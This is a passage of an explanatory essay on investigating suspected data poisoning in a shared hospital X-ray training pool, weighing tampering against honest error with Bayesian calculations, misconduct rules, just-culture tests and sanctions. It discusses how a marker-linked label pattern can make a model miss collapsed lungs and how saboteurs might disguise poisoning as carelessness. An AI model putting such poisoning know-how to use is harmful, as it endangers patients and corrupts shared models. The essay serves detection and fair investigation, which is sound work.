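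The investigator next checks the original scans. If the marker is missing from them, the investigator multiplies the first two products by 0.05 and the last two by 0.8. The 0.05 is above 0 because someone might have added the marker innocently, such as a clerk covering names. The 0.8 is below 1 because a saboteur might have used a marker that was already there. If the marker is in the originals, the multipliers are 0.95 and 0.2.

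| Explanation | At the start | After the clustered errors | If the marker is missing from the originals | If the marker is in the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fault | 80% | 73% | 24% | 82% |
| Carelessness | 15% | 14% | 4% | 15% |
| Malice by the contributor | 3% | 8% | 43% | 2% |
| Outside intrusion | 2% | 5% | 29% | 1% |

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly each result favours one explanation over another. Clustered errors are 3 times as probable under tampering as under accident (0.9 / 0.3), and a marker missing from the originals is 16 times as probable (0.8 / 0.05). Together, these two results multiply the odds of tampering by 48. Finding the marker in the originals would instead favour accident by a factor of 4.75.

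### Tampering without a known culprit

If the marker is missing, the probability of tampering is about 72 per cent, but the probability that Hospital C did it is only 43 per cent. Malice is still one and a half times as likely as intrusion, as it was at the start, because each piece of evidence is equally probable under either explanation. More evidence of the same kind could make tampering almost certain, but it could not raise the probability that the hospital did it above 60 per cent.

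To go further, the investigator needs evidence that is more probable if one culprit is responsible than if the other is. Suppose an access log shows that someone changed the images from a manager's account while that manager was on duty. The investigator might give this a probability of 0.6 if the contributor acted maliciously and 0.1 under each of the other explanations, since intruders steal passwords and managers edit files for good reasons. The probability of malice by the contributor then rises to 82 per cent, and that of intrusion falls to 9 per cent. The investigator still would not know from the log whether the manager acted alone or on the hospital's orders.

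### How common poisoning is

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and there is little evidence to base them on. The most direct evidence comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 people working with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3 per cent) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only two described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that a partner's employees, who felt threatened by automation, were stalling or sabotaging the labelling of training data.

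Another participant described a case that looked like poisoning but was caused by a badly configured filter. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

The survey measures how many practitioners had noticed poisoning, not the share of harmful data that someone had deliberately poisoned. Successful attacks may go unnoticed, and several participants gave no usable details. Participants who thought poisoning was irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data, but that reason does not apply to partners who pool their data.

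More recent sources give reasons for concern but no rate of poisoning. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, calls poisoning a practical method rather than a hypothetical one and describes four cases, including users who redirected Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None of the four involves an organisation caught poisoning a pool it had joined. Fortune (2025) reported on an experiment in which a tiny number of malicious documents affected language models of any size, and concluded that attacks could be much easier and become more common than people had assumed. That is a reason to try higher starting probabilities, although easy attacks may still be rare.

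Ordinary errors are much better documented. Bhadauria and colleagues describe them as widespread in real databases, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks label quality among the most significant problems with public chest X-ray collections. In *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification* (2024), a radiologist rechecked 328 X-rays whose hospital labels disagreed with a model's predictions. The hospital had recorded the wrong body part for 116 of them, and another 36 showed something outside the model's 14 categories. These were the images most likely to have bad labels, so the error rate in the whole archive would be much lower.

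It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that accident is much more likely than tampering, but the 5 per cent starting probability assigned to tampering at Hospital C is a guess. The right figure would be the share of tampering among cases where harm has already been traced to one contributor. That share may be higher than the share among all data errors, because saboteurs try to cause harm and most errors cause no harm that anyone notices.

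### Why base rates matter

A test that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the contributors it flags, just as CodeTracer flagged more clean files than poisoned ones. If 50 of 1,000 similar investigations involved tampering, a test that detects 90 per cent of tampering and wrongly flags 5 per cent of accidents would flag 45 tampered datasets and about 48 accidental ones.

The same effect appears in radiology labelling. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) considers a language model that reads reports for a disease affecting 10 per cent of patients and correctly labels 95 per cent of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, it would produce 45 false positives and at most 100 true positives.

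Ignoring base rates also leads people to confuse two probabilities. An accuser might mistake the chance of uniform noise producing the label errors at Hospital C, which is less than 1 in 10⁸⁷, for the chance that the hospital is innocent. But even after uniform noise is rejected, faulty software, an unusual clinic and sabotage are still possible explanations. The probability of each depends on how well it predicts the evidence and how likely it was to begin with.

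### Changing the starting probabilities

Nobody knows the right starting point, so the investigator should repeat the calculation with several. The table below keeps the same proportions within tampering (a 3:2 ratio of malice to intrusion) and within accident.

| Tampering at the start | Marker missing: tampering | Marker missing: malice by Hospital C | Marker in originals: tampering | Marker in originals: malice by Hospital C |
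|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 72% | 43% | 3% | 2% |
| 20% | 92% | 55% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 98% | 59% | 39% | 23% |

If the marker is missing, tampering is the likely explanation only if its starting probability was above about 2 per cent (1 in 49). Someone who thinks poisoning is rarer than that should still favour an accident.

Two other conclusions are more robust. If the marker is in the originals, accident remains the better explanation even for someone who began by thinking tampering and accident equally likely. The case against Hospital C itself is also not strong in any row. Even if malice were assumed to be nine times as likely as intrusion, the 43 per cent would rise only to about 64 per cent.

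The investigator should vary the other numbers too. The most important is the 0.05 probability that an innocent marker would be missing from the originals. If imaging systems often add markers on export, that figure might be 0.2, and the probability of tampering would fall from 72 to 39 per cent. The investigator can measure how often innocent markers are missing by checking the originals of marked images from the other nine hospitals.

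### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Much of the evidence about Hospital C is not independent. The errors cluster on marked images, the model learns those images quickly, and traceback gives them high scores, all largely because the marker nearly always appears with the label "no finding".

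Suppose the investigator gave each of these three observations a ratio of 3 and multiplied them. The combined ratio would be 27, and the probability of tampering would rise from 5 to 59 per cent. Counted once, the same pattern raises it to only 14 per cent. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence, A and B, is

P(A and B given explanation) = P(A given explanation) × P(B given A and explanation)

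Once the investigator knows that 780 of the 800 marked images have the same label, quick learning is expected under every explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost no evidence. Similarly, when two experts testify about the same access log, the second adds only some reassurance that neither misread it.

### Searching until someone looks odd

With enough comparisons, some honest hospital will stand out by chance. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest hospitals, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of ten honest hospitals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Running 20 such tests on each of the ten hospitals would produce about ten false alarms on average.

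Traceback involves a search of this kind, because the system built by Rose and colleagues ranks every data owner by score after a failure, and somebody always comes top. To judge a top score fairly, the investigator has to compare it with the usual top score among ten honest hospitals with ordinary defects. It is simpler to use the ranking only to decide where to look, and then rely on evidence that played no part in that choice. The original scans meet this condition because nobody had seen them when the trace led to Hospital C.

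### Leaving out an explanation

The percentages add up to 100 only because the investigator has assumed that one of the four explanations is true. The four leave out the possibility that a doctor falsified records to hide accidental lung collapses, which would be tampering but not poisoning.

Suppose the investigator gives this explanation a starting probability of 2 per cent, taken from honest fault, and under it expects the clustered errors with probability 0.9 and a marker in the originals with probability 0.95. If the marker is missing, little changes, because a doctor hiding accidents would have no reason to add one. If it is in the originals, the probability of this explanation is about 6 per cent, three times that of poisoning by the hospital. An investigator who had left the doctor out might have looked for a saboteur, even though a doctor with no interest in the model was the more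 probable culprit.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 43 or 82 per cent justifies a finding of malice depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the contributor acted maliciously. A finding of malice is false with probability 1 − p, and failing to make one is a mistake with probability p. If correct decisions cost nothing, a finding has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × cost of a false finding < p × cost of a miss

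Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false finding / (cost of a false finding + cost of a miss)

If a false finding does nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If they are equally harmful, it is 0.5. At Hospital C, a missing marker would give a probability of malice of 43 per cent, which is below both thresholds. Adding the manager's log raises it to 82 per cent, which is above 0.5 but still below 0.9.

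The partners would have to agree on how to weigh a false finding of malice against a missed saboteur, and they may disagree. A false finding could ruin a hospital's reputation and deprive the model of good data, while a miss could leave a saboteur free to harm patients. But the partners can remove the suspect images without deciding who is guilty, which makes a miss less harmful and so raises the threshold for a finding of malice. They should settle the relative weight of the two errors before they know whom it will affect, since a hospital under suspicion will think false findings worse than its accusers do.

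The formula also treats the decision as final. When the probability is close to the threshold and a decisive record is still available, getting the record before deciding is usually better.

### The American rules on research misconduct

Scientific institutions have faced the same problem for decades, and the US government addresses it in a regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. The US Department of Health and Human Services revised the regulation in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and the new version applies to allegations received since 1 January 2026. It covers biomedical and behavioural research that has, or is seeking, US Public Health Service funding. It might not cover a hospital data pool, but it shows how an existing system handles proof and intent.

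A finding of misconduct requires that the conduct depart significantly from accepted practice, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that a preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation. Preponderance means that the allegation is more likely true than not, or has a probability above 50 per cent. An institution that recommends a finding must also identify the individuals responsible, so a 72 per cent probability that somebody tampered with Hospital C's data would not be enough.

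The regulation defines the three states of mind as follows:

| State of mind | Definition in the regulation | Possible example at Hospital C |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Aiming to carry out the act | Someone relabels collapsed lungs |
| Knowing | Being aware of the act | Someone submits labels they know to be invented |
| Reckless | Being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | A manager suspects an annotator of inventing labels and sends them anyway |

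Intent in this sense is easier to prove than poisoning because it requires only that the person meant to do the act. The annotator on piece rates would meet that standard, so a finding under Part 93 would not establish that anyone wanted to change the model.

According to the Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026), non-binding guidance from the HHS office that oversees these cases, proving recklessness requires showing that the person knew of the risk in the particular circumstances and was indifferent to it. Showing that they departed from accepted practice or should have taken more care isn't enough. A manager who never checked the export software would be careless, which is not misconduct under these rules. Even a manager who ignored a warning about a software bug might not count as reckless, because the known risk has to be one of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

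The guidance also lists evidence that can support a finding of intentional and knowing misconduct, such as manipulated images, a motive, and falsifications that all favour one hypothesis. One-sided errors need careful interpretation when software produces the labels, because a default value also sends every error in one direction.

### Who has to prove honest error

Under Part 93, the institution or HHS has to prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence. The accused has to prove any affirmative defence, meaning a separate reason why they should not be held responsible, by the same standard. The regulation excludes honest error from the definition of misconduct rather than describing it as an affirmative defence, and it requires whoever decides the case to give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. If the accused shows that honest error is as likely as misconduct,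 they should therefore be cleared, because the institution has not shown that misconduct is more likely.

The accused cannot simply claim a mistake and leave the institution to disprove it. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), also non-binding guidance, says that institutions need not rule out honest error when there is no evidence of it, but must consider any such evidence, whoever supplied it. It recommends checking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it belongs to a pattern, and whether other researchers could easily have made it. It also suggests noting whether the person explains how the error happened or merely admits to it. At Hospital C, a rerun of the pipeline that reproduced the same 100 wrong labels would be strong evidence of honest error, even if the investigator had arranged the rerun and the hospital had offered no defence.

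Missing records can count against the accused under certain conditions. HHS treats destroyed records as evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the person destroyed them intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. It also counts a person's refusal to provide records they claim to have. Institutions may draw adverse conclusions in other circumstances where appropriate. Each of these facts would have its own likelihood ratio in the calculation, and the ratio would be lower if an innocent hospital might also have had reasons to lose or withhold the records.

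Partners who borrow these rules should consider whether they also want the 0.5 threshold. It gives equal weight to a false finding and a miss, and it would allow a finding against Hospital C once the manager's log became known.

### The objection from false precision

A fair objection is that the calculation makes guesses look like measurements. Nobody has counted how often hospitals poison shared data or how often honest faults produce clustered errors. A committee that hears "43 per cent" may forget that the inputs are guesses, and an investigator who already suspects the hospital can adjust them until the result suggests deliberate poisoning.

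The usual reply is that people who judge without numbers rely on the same guesses but don't state them. Someone who calls the missing marker "damning" has also assumed that innocent explanations for it are rare. Once 0.05 is written down, the hospital can challenge the figure and the investigator can test it. To make the inputs harder to adjust, several people can write down their probabilities independently before anyone retrieves the scans.

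The reply justifies doing the calculation, but not reporting a single figure. If the starting probability of tampering could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, and the ratio for a missing marker anywhere from 4 to 16, the final probability of tampering ranges from 11 to 92 per cent, and the probability of malice by Hospital C from about 6 to 55 per cent. An honest report would give those ranges and the assumptions behind them. Even 55 per cent is far below 90 per cent, so partners who disagreed about the inputs within these limits could still agree that a missing marker alone would not justify a finding of malice against the hospital.

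## Matching sanctions and future trust to the finding

The partners have to act even if the investigator can say only that someone at Hospital C may have poisoned the data. Some measures protect patients whatever the cause, so the partners can take them at once. Penalties should wait for a finding because they depend on who was at fault and how serious the fault was.

### Measures that do not depend on intent

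The most urgent task is to stop the harm. Hospitals that use the model can switch it off, or have a radiologist read every scan that has a bright marker in the corner. The partners should also remove the 800 marked images from training but keep untouched copies as evidence. Correcting only the 100 wrong labels might not stop the marker from misleading the model.

The partners then retrain the model on the other 199,200 images and test it on images of collapsed lungs with and without a marker. If the new model still fails, another hospital's images may contain the same pattern.

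Every hospital that used the old model also needs to know which scans to read again, since a patient with a missed collapsed lung may still need treatment. The notice should describe the defect without suggesting a motive.

Deciding what to do with Hospital C's other 19,200 images is harder. Anyone who tampered with the marked ones could have changed others too, but removing everything would shrink the pool by a tenth. A compromise is to hold these images back until blind readers have checked a sample from each machine and clinic.

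### A response for each finding

Hospitals already grade their responses to staff whose actions harm patients. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a review of how hospitals handle mistakes, recommends redesigning the system after a human error, coaching people who take risks without recognising them, and considering discipline for those who consciously disregard a substantial risk. It bases the response on the behaviour rather than on the damage alone. A data pool could likewise set a response for each level of fault.

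| Finding | Response | Later deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | Help with repairing the data, and no penalty | Normal terms |
| Carelessness | The contributor corrects its process and its data | Closer checks until several deliveries pass |
| Recklessness | A formal warning and a share of the retraining costs | An outside check before each delivery, and exclusion if it happens again |
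| Fabrication for gain | Repayment of what the invented data earned, and possibly a report of fraud | None from whoever invented the data |
| Alteration for privacy or protest | An approved way to hide names, or a chance to withdraw from the pool | Normal terms once the contributor agrees to leave the data unaltered |
| Poisoning meant to harm | Exclusion, repayment and referral to the authorities | None from whoever was responsible |
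| Not determined | No penalty | Closer checks for a fixed period |

The penalty should fall on whoever was at fault. If an intruder poisoned Hospital C's files, the hospital should answer only for any carelessness that let the intruder in. If one employee acted alone, the partners can bar that person and keep working with the hospital.

A finding of "not determined" needs its own rule, because partners who still suspect a contributor may otherwise punish it informally. The rule should forbid exclusion, public accusation and demands for repayment. It can still allow closer checks, because a measure that places little burden on an innocent hospital is worth taking even when the probability of malice is low. Closer checks also make a second attack harder for a saboteur who hoped for this finding. They should be the same for every contributor with an unexplained harmful defect, and they should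 end on a date set in advance unless new evidence appears.

A second unexplained defect would justify another investigation but would not prove malice. Suppose each of ten honest hospitals has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of such a defect in any year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them has defects in two or more years is about 15 per cent.

### Culpability tests from aviation and medicine

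To place a person on the ladder, the partners need a consistent way to judge fault. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, set out a decision tree for acts that contribute to accidents. It is part of what Reason calls a just culture, in which people can report mistakes safely but know which behaviour will lead to punishment. The investigator takes one act at a time and works through these questions:

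1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, the act may be sabotage, which an organisation probably cannot deal with internally.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, they are usually highly culpable, though a medical reason may reduce the blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? This may be reckless if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Otherwise, the system led the person to break them.
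4. Would someone with similar qualifications and experience have done the same? If not, the person may have been negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error.
5. If a comparable person would have done the same, does this person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but such a history suggests a need for training or counselling.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines a competent peer in the same position, with only the information available at the time. If the peer would probably have done the same, blaming the individual only hides the weakness in the system. Reason also suggests asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they would not make the same kind of error.

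NHS England's *A just culture guide* adapted Reason's work for hospital staff. It starts with a test for deliberate harm, then covers health, foresight, substitution and mitigating circumstances. The foresight test is whether the person knowingly departed from a workable procedure in routine use. Even after a finding of deliberate harm, the guide calls for a wider investigation into why nothing protected the patients.

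The Social Partnership Forum, which brings together NHS employers, unions and government, states that NHS England's *Being fair tool* has replaced this guide. The tool puts substitution first, foresight second and deliberate harm third. Managers may use it only after an investigation of the wider system has started and has raised concerns about an individual.

The newer order suits a data pool because an investigator can often find out what competent peers would have done without knowing what anyone intended. One weakness is that a saboteur who copies ordinary errors will have done what an honest peer might do. NHS England allows for this by letting managers continue past the substitution test if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

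### Applying the tests to Hospital C

Suppose the labels turn out to be wrong because the export software misread the follow-up clinic's phrase "no new findings". The act to judge is the data manager's decision to send the labels. The manager meant no harm, so the main question is whether a competent manager elsewhere would have caught the fault.

The investigator can test this by giving the same reports and labels, mixed with ordinary ones, to data managers at the other nine hospitals and having them carry out their usual checks without knowing that anything was wrong. This also guards against hindsight, which makes a fault look obvious once someone has found it.

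Many of the nine would probably miss the problem. The 100 errors make up 0.5 per cent of Hospital C's images, so a manager who compared 200 random labels with their reports would have a 37 per cent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of finding no errors. A manager who found one might take it for an isolated mistake. If most of the nine would have sent the data, Hospital C's manager should not be blamed.

The manager would probably have been reckless if they had read a warning about the phrase and sent the labels anyway, breaking a written rule that others followed.

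If an annotator entered "no finding" without opening the images, the investigator should look at the working conditions. If the labelling firm paid so little per image that no annotator could afford to read the images properly, the procedure was unworkable, and much of the fault lies with the firm.

Reason's tree is less helpful for the doctor who falsified records to hide accidents. The doctor intended to deceive the hospital but not to mislead a model, so the answer to the tree's first question depends on which consequences the investigator considers. The partners would have to treat the falsified records and the damage to the model separately.

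The tests also cannot identify who changed a file. And if all ten hospitals send labels without checking them, the substitution test clears them all, however poor that practice is.

### Whether protection increases reporting

Partners will find defects sooner if contributors report their own, but contributors may keep quiet if they expect punishment. The clearest examples of organisations promising to protect people who report themselves come from aviation. The US regulator waives penalties for pilots who report their own violations within ten days to a system run by NASA. The violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. According to Reason, the system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

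Denmark went further in August 2001, with a law that made reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN aviation agency, states that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent over two years. But the law also made reporting mandatory, so the increase does not show how much the protection contributed.

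The threat of punishment may discourage reporting. Moxon, writing for FlightGlobal, describes the prosecution of three Dutch air traffic controllers after a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50 per cent fall in reporting.

A count of reports can miss what people leave out of them. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) followed an organisation with 1,400 employees for two years as it replaced reports to line managers with confidential reports to safety staff. The number of reports rose, and employees said in interviews that their main reason for reporting more was the chance to make a difference, ahead of the lack of punishment. Under the old system, they had often confessed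 to an error quickly because a short confession ended the inquiry. A hospital in a data pool might likewise admit to "an export problem" to avoid further questions, so the partners should require the source records along with the admission.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in just culture and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The staff nurses' scores for error reporting rose, but the study had no control group, and the scores came from a questionnaire rather than a count of reports. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 US hospitals. Most of the hospitals had adopted just culture, yet they reported no improvement in how punitively they responded to errors, and Edwards found no link between adopting it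 and quality ratings.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations treat staff after an incident. Protecting staff probably encourages them to report incidents, but this is uncertain because none of the studies followed staff over time to measure the effect on reporting. A written policy may do little if managers keep blaming people.

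A data pool could adapt the American waiver. A contributor that reports a defect within a fixed time, before anyone complains, and hands over its source records would owe no repayment and keep its place in the pool. It would lose this protection if the investigator later found that it had tampered or been reckless.

### Whether fault should matter

Some partners may prefer to avoid the question of fault. Under liability without fault, a contributor pays for the harm its data cause, whatever the reason. This is simple because the injured party has to prove only that the data caused the harm. It also gives contributors a reason to take precautions that no rule requires, which is useful because a hospital usually knows the weaknesses of its own clinics better than its partners do.

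The cost of liability may drive small contributors away. Suppose a clinic earns $20,000 a year from the pool and has a 1 in 200 chance each year of supplying a defect that does $10 million of harm (invented figures). Its expected liability is $50,000 a year, so it would do better to leave, even if it takes every reasonable precaution. A large hospital group could spread the risk or insure against it.

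Liability without fault also gives contributors a reason to hide defects. Suppose a hospital finds a defect that has done $1 million of harm. If it says nothing, the harm will grow to $3 million, but there is only a 1 in 5 chance that anyone will trace the defect to the hospital. Reporting therefore costs the hospital $1 million, while silence has an expected cost of $600,000. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the partners would have to charge more than $5 million for a concealed defect or less than $600,000 for one that the hospital reported early.

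Fairness is another objection to expelling contributors after their first harmful defect. Reason cites a 1978 British ruling that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard is enough to justify dismissal. He objects that everyone makes errors, so every pilot and control-room operator would eventually deserve to lose their job. A pool that applied the same rule would eventually lose its honest contributors.

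Liability for fault avoids these results. A contributor that took reasonable care owes nothing, so it has no financial reason to hide an unavoidable defect. The partners also do not always have to prove a state of mind, because negligence, as Reason explains, depends only on what a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided.

But a lighter penalty for carelessness gives attackers a reason to appear careless. A saboteur could keep poor records, share a password and leave an old program running, then blame the damage on these lapses. The wider the gap between the penalties for carelessness and malice, the more valuable this excuse becomes. Closing the gap would remove that advantage, but it would also punish honest mistakes as severely as sabotage.

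The partners can partly separate compensation from blame. Each member would pay into a common fund according to its size, and the fund could compensate injured patients and cover retraining whatever the cause. It would then recover money only from members that were reckless or worse. Small clinics could afford to stay, but every member would have slightly less reason to be careful because the others would share the cost of its mistakes.

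### How collection standards reduce an attacker's cover

Carelessness is a less useful excuse when the partners have agreed on standards, because breaking them is a fault whatever the motive. The partners could require each contributor to keep its source records, log every label change under a named account, save the database search that selected the images, and have a second person check a sample of labels from every machine and clinic.

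The last rule would have made a large difference at Hospital C. If all the marked images came from one clinic, a check of 50 of them would have found about six wrong labels on average, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.1 per cent. The hospital could then hardly claim to have done the check and noticed nothing, so it must have skipped the check, ignored the result or falsified it. The partners could penalise any of these without proving who wanted to harm the model.

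An insider who poisoned the data while following every rule would leave evidence. For example, one who selected genuine scans to create a misleading pattern would have to save the search that found them. Breaking a rule would itself bring a penalty. A determined saboteur might accept a small one, so the penalty should increase with each breach, and a missing record should prompt an outside check.

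Standards have to be workable, a condition found in both Reason's tree and the NHS tests. If a small clinic has no second person who can read X-rays, the partners should pay for one or check the sample themselves. Otherwise, requiring a second check would drive away the same contributors that liability without fault would, or lead them to sign forms for checks they had not done.

### Trust after the verdict

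An honest but unreliable hospital can repair its software, and a new blind reading of its labels will show whether they have improved. The same reading is weaker evidence about a malicious contributor, who may send good data until the checks end. A fixed probation therefore suits the honest hospital but not a malicious contributor, who would know how long to wait. If the partners ever readmit a contributor found to have poisoned data, they should keep checking its data at random for as long as it belongs to the pool.

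Software that assumes contributors behave consistently has the same problem. Gupta and colleagues left contributors who switch between honest, unreliable and malicious roles to future work, so the results for MUD-HoG do not show how well it would handle a hospital that has reformed or an attacker who behaves honestly at first.

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, tested what happens when attackers acquire good reputations. Their system weights each training example using four scores: how well its gradient agrees with those of similar examples, whether anyone has verified the data, the contributor's record, and the data's age. In one simulation, 30 per cent of the examples in a small wine dataset were bad, and reputations were fairly accurate. Adding verification and reputation to the gradient score cut the model's error rate from 12.4 to 4.6 per cent.

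In another simulation, 40 per cent of the attackers had better verification and reputation scores than typical honest contributors. Blending these scores with the gradient score then produced 22.9 per cent more errors on the wine data than using the gradient score alone, and 4.3 per cent more on a breast cancer dataset. The results varied widely between trials, but trusting the verification and reputation scores became risky.

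Zahn and colleagues propose a fallback that ignores reputation when it no longer correlates with the gradient score. The fallback brought the error rate back down to that of the gradient score alone, but no lower. On a third dataset, the gradient score had an error rate of 34.1 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for no defence.

Another problem is that the system could give full weight to a saboteur at one of ten respected hospitals. It weights all examples equally if every contributor's verification score multiplied by its reputation score exceeds 0.35. In the range of values that Zahn and colleagues suggest, an established institution might score 0.65 for verification and 0.8 for reputation, which gives 0.52, so all ten hospitals could exceed the threshold. Zahn and colleagues also simulated all the reputations and did not test backdoors.

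Reputation systems also have to treat newcomers fairly. Zahn and colleagues suggest starting newcomers at a reputation of 0.3 to 0.5, and contributors with a history of poor data at 0.1 to 0.3. Someone with a bad record could therefore gain by returning under a new name. A hospital could hardly do that, but an online annotator could, so the partners should verify identities before giving newcomers the higher score.

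Expelling an honest contributor can also remove cases that nobody else has, which is why MUD-HoG keeps unreliable contributors at reduced weight. Suppose Hospital C had supplied 45 of the pool's 50 images of a rare lung disease. Without them, the model might miss most patients with that disease, even if its overall accuracy hardly changed. Halving the hospital's weight would reduce the influence of those 45 images as well as the doubtful ones. It would be better to quarantine the marked images and give the rare cases full weight once two outside readers had confirmed their labels.

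### Forgiving errors in repeated dealings

Partners who will work together for years also have to decide how often to forgive. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

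The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It works badly when players make mistakes. If two players use it and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting and earning 1 point each a round.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied strategies that allow for such mistakes. Nowak explains in Plus Magazine that a simple strategy of this kind is defined by how likely a player is to cooperate after the other player cooperates, and how likely after the other player defects. Generous tit for tat always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Frozen Evolution, a book on evolutionary biology, gives the rate of forgiveness as 30 per cent.

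The exact limit depends on the payoffs. Let q be the probability of forgiving a defection. A player who defects once against a cooperating partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in that round. If the partner retaliates in the next round, which happens with probability 1 − q, the player cooperates and gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting does not pay as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, which gives q ≤ 1/3

A player who always defects would average 5q + (1 − q) points a round. This is no more than the 3 points for cooperation if q is at most 1/2, so the limit of one third is stricter. The generous strategy therefore forgives one defection in three. If one of two generous players defects by accident, each defection leads to another with probability 2/3, so two more follow on average.

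In a data pool, a harmful delivery looks like a defection even when it was an accident. The partners can forgive it by removing the bad data and returning to normal terms. Forgiving at random would be unfair, because two hospitals with the same fault could receive different treatment. The partners could instead impose two thirds of the full penalty every time, which is the same average penalty as forgiving a third of cases at random.

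The fraction would be different in a real pool, where nobody has measured the payoffs. It also falls as the gain from a single defection rises. If a defector got 7 points instead of 5, they would gain 4 points and lose only 3 to retaliation, so defecting would pay off even if the partner never forgave. A saboteur who needs to poison the model only once may be in this position. Generosity therefore suits ordinary carelessness between partners who expect to keep working together, but it will not deter someone who plans to leave after doing the damage.
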